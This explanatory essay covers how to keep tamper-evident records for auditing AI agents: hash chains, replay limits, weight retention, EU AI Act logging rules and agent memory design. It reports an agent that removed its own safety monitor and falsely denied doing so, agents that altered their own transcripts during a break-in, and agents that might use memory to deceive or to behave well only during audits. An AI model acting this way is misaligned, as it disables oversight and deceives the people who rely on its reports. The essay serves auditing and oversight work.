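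### An agent that gave a false account

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that shows why an agent's own account can't replace a preserved record. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent migrating a program removed the program's connection to a safety monitor to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

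Comparing the code before and after would show that the connection was gone, but not what the agent believed when it denied this. The agent may have known that its answer was false, or the removal may have dropped out of its context, leaving it to guess. A developer would fix these two problems differently, and would need a copy of what the model read and wrote when it made the denial to tell them apart.

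ABC News also reports that the agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard and had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. Auditors couldn't have learned that from the changed code alone. OpenAI still has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so even a company with unusually good access to its own agents can have trouble working out why one acted as it did.

Outsiders know about the case because OpenAI chose to publish it. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company had introduced a voluntary process for such disclosures in September. Developers who use OpenAI's models have to keep their own evidence. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI tells them to preserve the request and response IDs, the tool calls and their application records when its monitoring stops an agent. An ID is no use, though, once OpenAI has deleted the response it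 points to.

The record also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had made small changes to some of their own transcripts.

### Hash-chained logs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

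*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ),

where *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before hashing them. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records like this in 1991, as a way to date digital documents.

Suppose entry 1 is the registry page of 2 March, entry 2 is the payment and entry 3 is the revocation notice. If someone at the firm later changes a word in entry 1, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ all change. An auditor who received *h*₃ on 10 March will see that the log no longer matches it.

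Anyone who controls the whole log can change entry 1 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will look consistent. The firm therefore has to send its latest hash regularly to someone it doesn't control, such as the auditor or a timestamping service. If it does this every midnight, it could still rewrite the payment entry without detection on the evening of 5 March, but not the next day.

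A hash chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since its hash left the firm, but not that the entry was true. If the agent wrote "checked the registry today" on 5 March without checking, the chain would preserve that false statement. Entries that the surrounding software writes, such as the registry page as it arrived, are better evidence than entries the agent writes about itself.

A chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, either. To find gaps, the auditor has to compare the log with records that other organizations hold. If the bank's list of payments includes one with no matching log entry, the log is incomplete. The certifying body may have a record of when it delivered the revocation notice. If that record gave 4 March instead of 10 March, the auditor would have to ask where the notice was when the agent paid.

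### Why a replay can give a different answer

An engineer with the right weights and the full input can rerun the model to see whether it still pays the supplier, but must first replace the agent's tools with recorded responses. Otherwise the model would check today's registry, which lists the certificate as revoked, or might pay the supplier a second time.

Even then the answer may differ. A model normally chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so an exact replay needs the same random numbers. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which should make its output repeatable, but on ordinary servers the output often still varies between runs.

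In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same request repeatedly at temperature 0. They asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

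The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which they add numbers. The model's output can therefore depend on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and everything after that token may change.

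He and colleagues rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. Most providers have little reason to accept that delay for a possible audit.

Different hardware can have larger effects. In 2025, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 while varying the number and type of processors and the number of inputs processed together. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

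The servers may also have been faulty when the agent made the decision. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three separate bugs had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over several weeks. In the worst hour, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the agent had paid during that hour, an auditor who replayed the decision on repaired servers would be testing a system that worked better than the one that made it.

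A replay is still worth doing if the auditor treats it as a sample. If the model pays in 100 out of 100 replays, the chance that it would decline under those conditions is probably below about 3%. That is good evidence of what the model tended to do with this input, but only the record shows what it did on 5 March.

An engineer can also check a logged answer without generating a new one. The software feeds the logged text to the model and computes the probability the model assigns to each successive token. Small differences can't build up, because each prediction is based on the logged text. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published a method of this kind that also uses the original random seed. With 300 tokens of output, an auditor could use it to determine almost without error whether a provider had run a heavily compressed version of the model instead of the real one. The seed is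 therefore worth logging with the other settings if the provider discloses it.

### Who keeps the old model

All of these checks require the model's weights from 5 March. The firm can keep its own copy if it runs an open-weight model, but if it rents a model, it depends on the provider to keep one.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep the results. Its reasons included research on older models and the models' possible welfare, but auditors could also use the archive.

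The commitment covers only part of what an auditor needs. It includes preserving the weights, but not giving outsiders access to them or preserving the server software of the time, which can affect the model's answers. Preserving an adapter is left to the customer who trained it.

In April 2025, when OpenAI was retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT, Sam Altman made a much less formal promise, writing that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. That promise covers one famous model, but most of the checkpoints that audits will concern are obscure. A company that retrains its model as often as Cursor does would need a routine for keeping every version.

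### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, can also count. An agent that screened job applicants would be high-risk, but one that pays suppliers probably is not, so the firm in the example may have no duty under the Act to log anything.

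The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems, most private users | Only after a significant change in design |
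| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the organizations that use it supervise its operation.

The article specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that looks for a face in a database. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The rule doesn't require logging the input when there was no match, so if a system wrongly missed someone, auditors could have no input to examine.

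For all other high-risk systems, providers have to work out which events are relevant. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Technical standards should eventually help, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for amending the Act.

Article 12 does not mention what a system believed. A change to an agent's memory could well count as a relevant event, because a false entry about a job applicant can lead to a wrongful rejection. A cautious provider would log such changes and which entries the model read. But a provider that logged only times, tool calls and decisions could reasonably argue that it had complied.

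The logs also don't have to be kept for long. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organization that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for providers.

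Keeping logs for six months would be enough for an audit on 15 April but not for one the following spring. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises some of these systems directly, has five years to act on an infringement. The July amendment lets the Office order a company to retain all the data the Office needs for an assessment, but the order can't recover a log that the company has already deleted.

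The Act addresses systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires their developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Recital 155 describes monitoring after release as a way to catch risks from these systems. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. None of these provisions requires anyone to keep the weights from before each change. A firm could retrain its hiring agent every night, log every event, and still have no copy of the model that rejected a particular applicant.

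### Whether inputs and outputs are enough

Many engineers would consider this list excessive and keep only inputs and outputs. They have a good argument, because the exact text and a checkpoint are in principle enough to recompute the model's state. If "input" means every token the model read and "output" means every token it wrote, including its reasoning, the minimum record adds little to them beyond labels and dates.

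But few logs are that complete, and even a complete one covers only the session in which the agent paid. The belief began in a different session, on 2 March. The input of 5 March includes the entry "certificate valid", but only the memory's history shows when the agent wrote it and from what source. The revocation notice isn't in that input or output, so without the later correction the auditor wouldn't know anything had been wrong.

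*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs don't record enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what. These logs usually record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors.

Suppose a manager had approved the payment on 5 March. The manager assumed the agent had checked the certificate that morning, and the agent took the approval to mean that the certificate needed no further check. The log would contain a request, an approval and a payment, all in order. To find the mistake, the auditor would need to know what the manager saw on the approval screen and which checks the firm had assigned to the agent.

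The minimum record may also be more than some decisions need. An agent that sorts newsletters doesn't need seven kinds of evidence for each email. The firm could keep the full record for payments, contracts and decisions about people, and a simple log for the rest. It would have to set the level of record by type of action, because it can't know in advance which payment someone will question.

### What it costs to keep all this

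Text takes up little space. A context of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes, so an agent that made 1,000 model calls a day with contexts of that size would produce about 73 gigabytes in six months. Most of that would be repeated copies of the same documents, so storing each document once would take far less space.

Weights take up more space. A model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so nightly copies for six months would need almost 10 terabytes. If the firm trained only adapters with less than 1% as many weights, six months of nightly adapter copies would fit into 100 gigabytes.

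Saving the model's internal state would avoid the problems of replay, but it is usually impractical. For Llama 3 70B, the keys and values for one context of 100,000 tokens take up about 33 gigabytes, around 80,000 times as much as the text. Keeping the text and the weights and recomputing the state when someone needs it makes more sense.

Security is a bigger concern than storage. The record contains the suppliers' bank details, the firm's instructions to its agent and everything the agent has read, including information no longer in the agent's memory, so a thief would learn more from it than from the agent itself. The firm can limit the damage by encrypting the record, keeping the keys elsewhere and logging everyone who reads it.

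The hardest conflict is with data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can often require an organization to erase their personal data. Exceptions apply, for example, when another law requires the organization to keep the data or when it needs them for a legal claim. The firm could therefore probably keep the record of a disputed payment until the dispute ended, but it would have a much weaker case for keeping every record indefinitely in case an auditor wanted it.

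Suppose the registry page of 2 March included an inspector's phone number, and the inspector asks the firm to erase it. Deleting the number would break the hash chain at that entry. If the log contained only a hash of the number, anyone could recover the number by hashing every possible phone number until one matched. This would take a computer minutes at most.

A better method is to encrypt each person's details with a separate key before adding them to the log. To erase the details, the firm destroys the key. The hash covers the encrypted text, which hasn't changed, so the chain remains valid and the auditor can still read the rest of the page. Some regulators might not accept this as erasure.

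Weights have no equivalent of a separate key for each person. If the nightly training included the inspector's number, every checkpoint since then may contain it, and deleting those checkpoints would also destroy the evidence of what the agent believed. European data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous. A firm that wants to keep its checkpoints should remove personal details from the notes before training on them.

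### Agents with access to their own history

A complete history can also create risks if the agent itself can use it. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) examines what happens when agents can remember particular events they took part in. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so people will need its memories to monitor it and an accurate history of what it did to explain why it acted.

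The same memories could help an agent deceive. To keep up a deception for weeks, it has to remember what it did and what it has told people. It could also learn when safety audits usually take place and behave well only then. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This evidence is only indirect, because a scratchpad for one task is very different from a memory of past events.

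DeChant proposes four principles for such memories:

- People should be able to interpret them.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- They should be in a format that users can separate from the rest of the system.
- Agents should not be able to edit them.

The ban on editing would prevent an agent from making its performance look better by changing its memory of what it did. Taken literally, it would also stop the purchasing agent from correcting its certificate entry on 10 March. A versioned store lets the agent add a correction without changing the earlier entry.

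Letting users delete memories is more troublesome for an audit. DeChant has good reasons for allowing it, including privacy and safety, but the purchasing firm is also a user. If the revocation notice had arrived on 4 March, the firm would have a motive to delete the entry that showed this.

The firm could meet both needs with two separate stores. The agent would use an ordinary working memory, which staff could correct or delete. The surrounding software would write the audit record, and neither the agent nor the staff who run it could change it. Erasure requests would go through a documented procedure that left a visible gap in the audit record.

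The agent wouldn't normally need to read the audit record. DeChant points out that an agent's history is easy to withhold because it exists nowhere else, whereas an agent with internet access can find almost any public fact. But without access to its history, an agent can only guess when a manager asks why it made a payment in March. The software could fetch the relevant entry for that question, show it to the agent and the manager, and log that the agent had read it.
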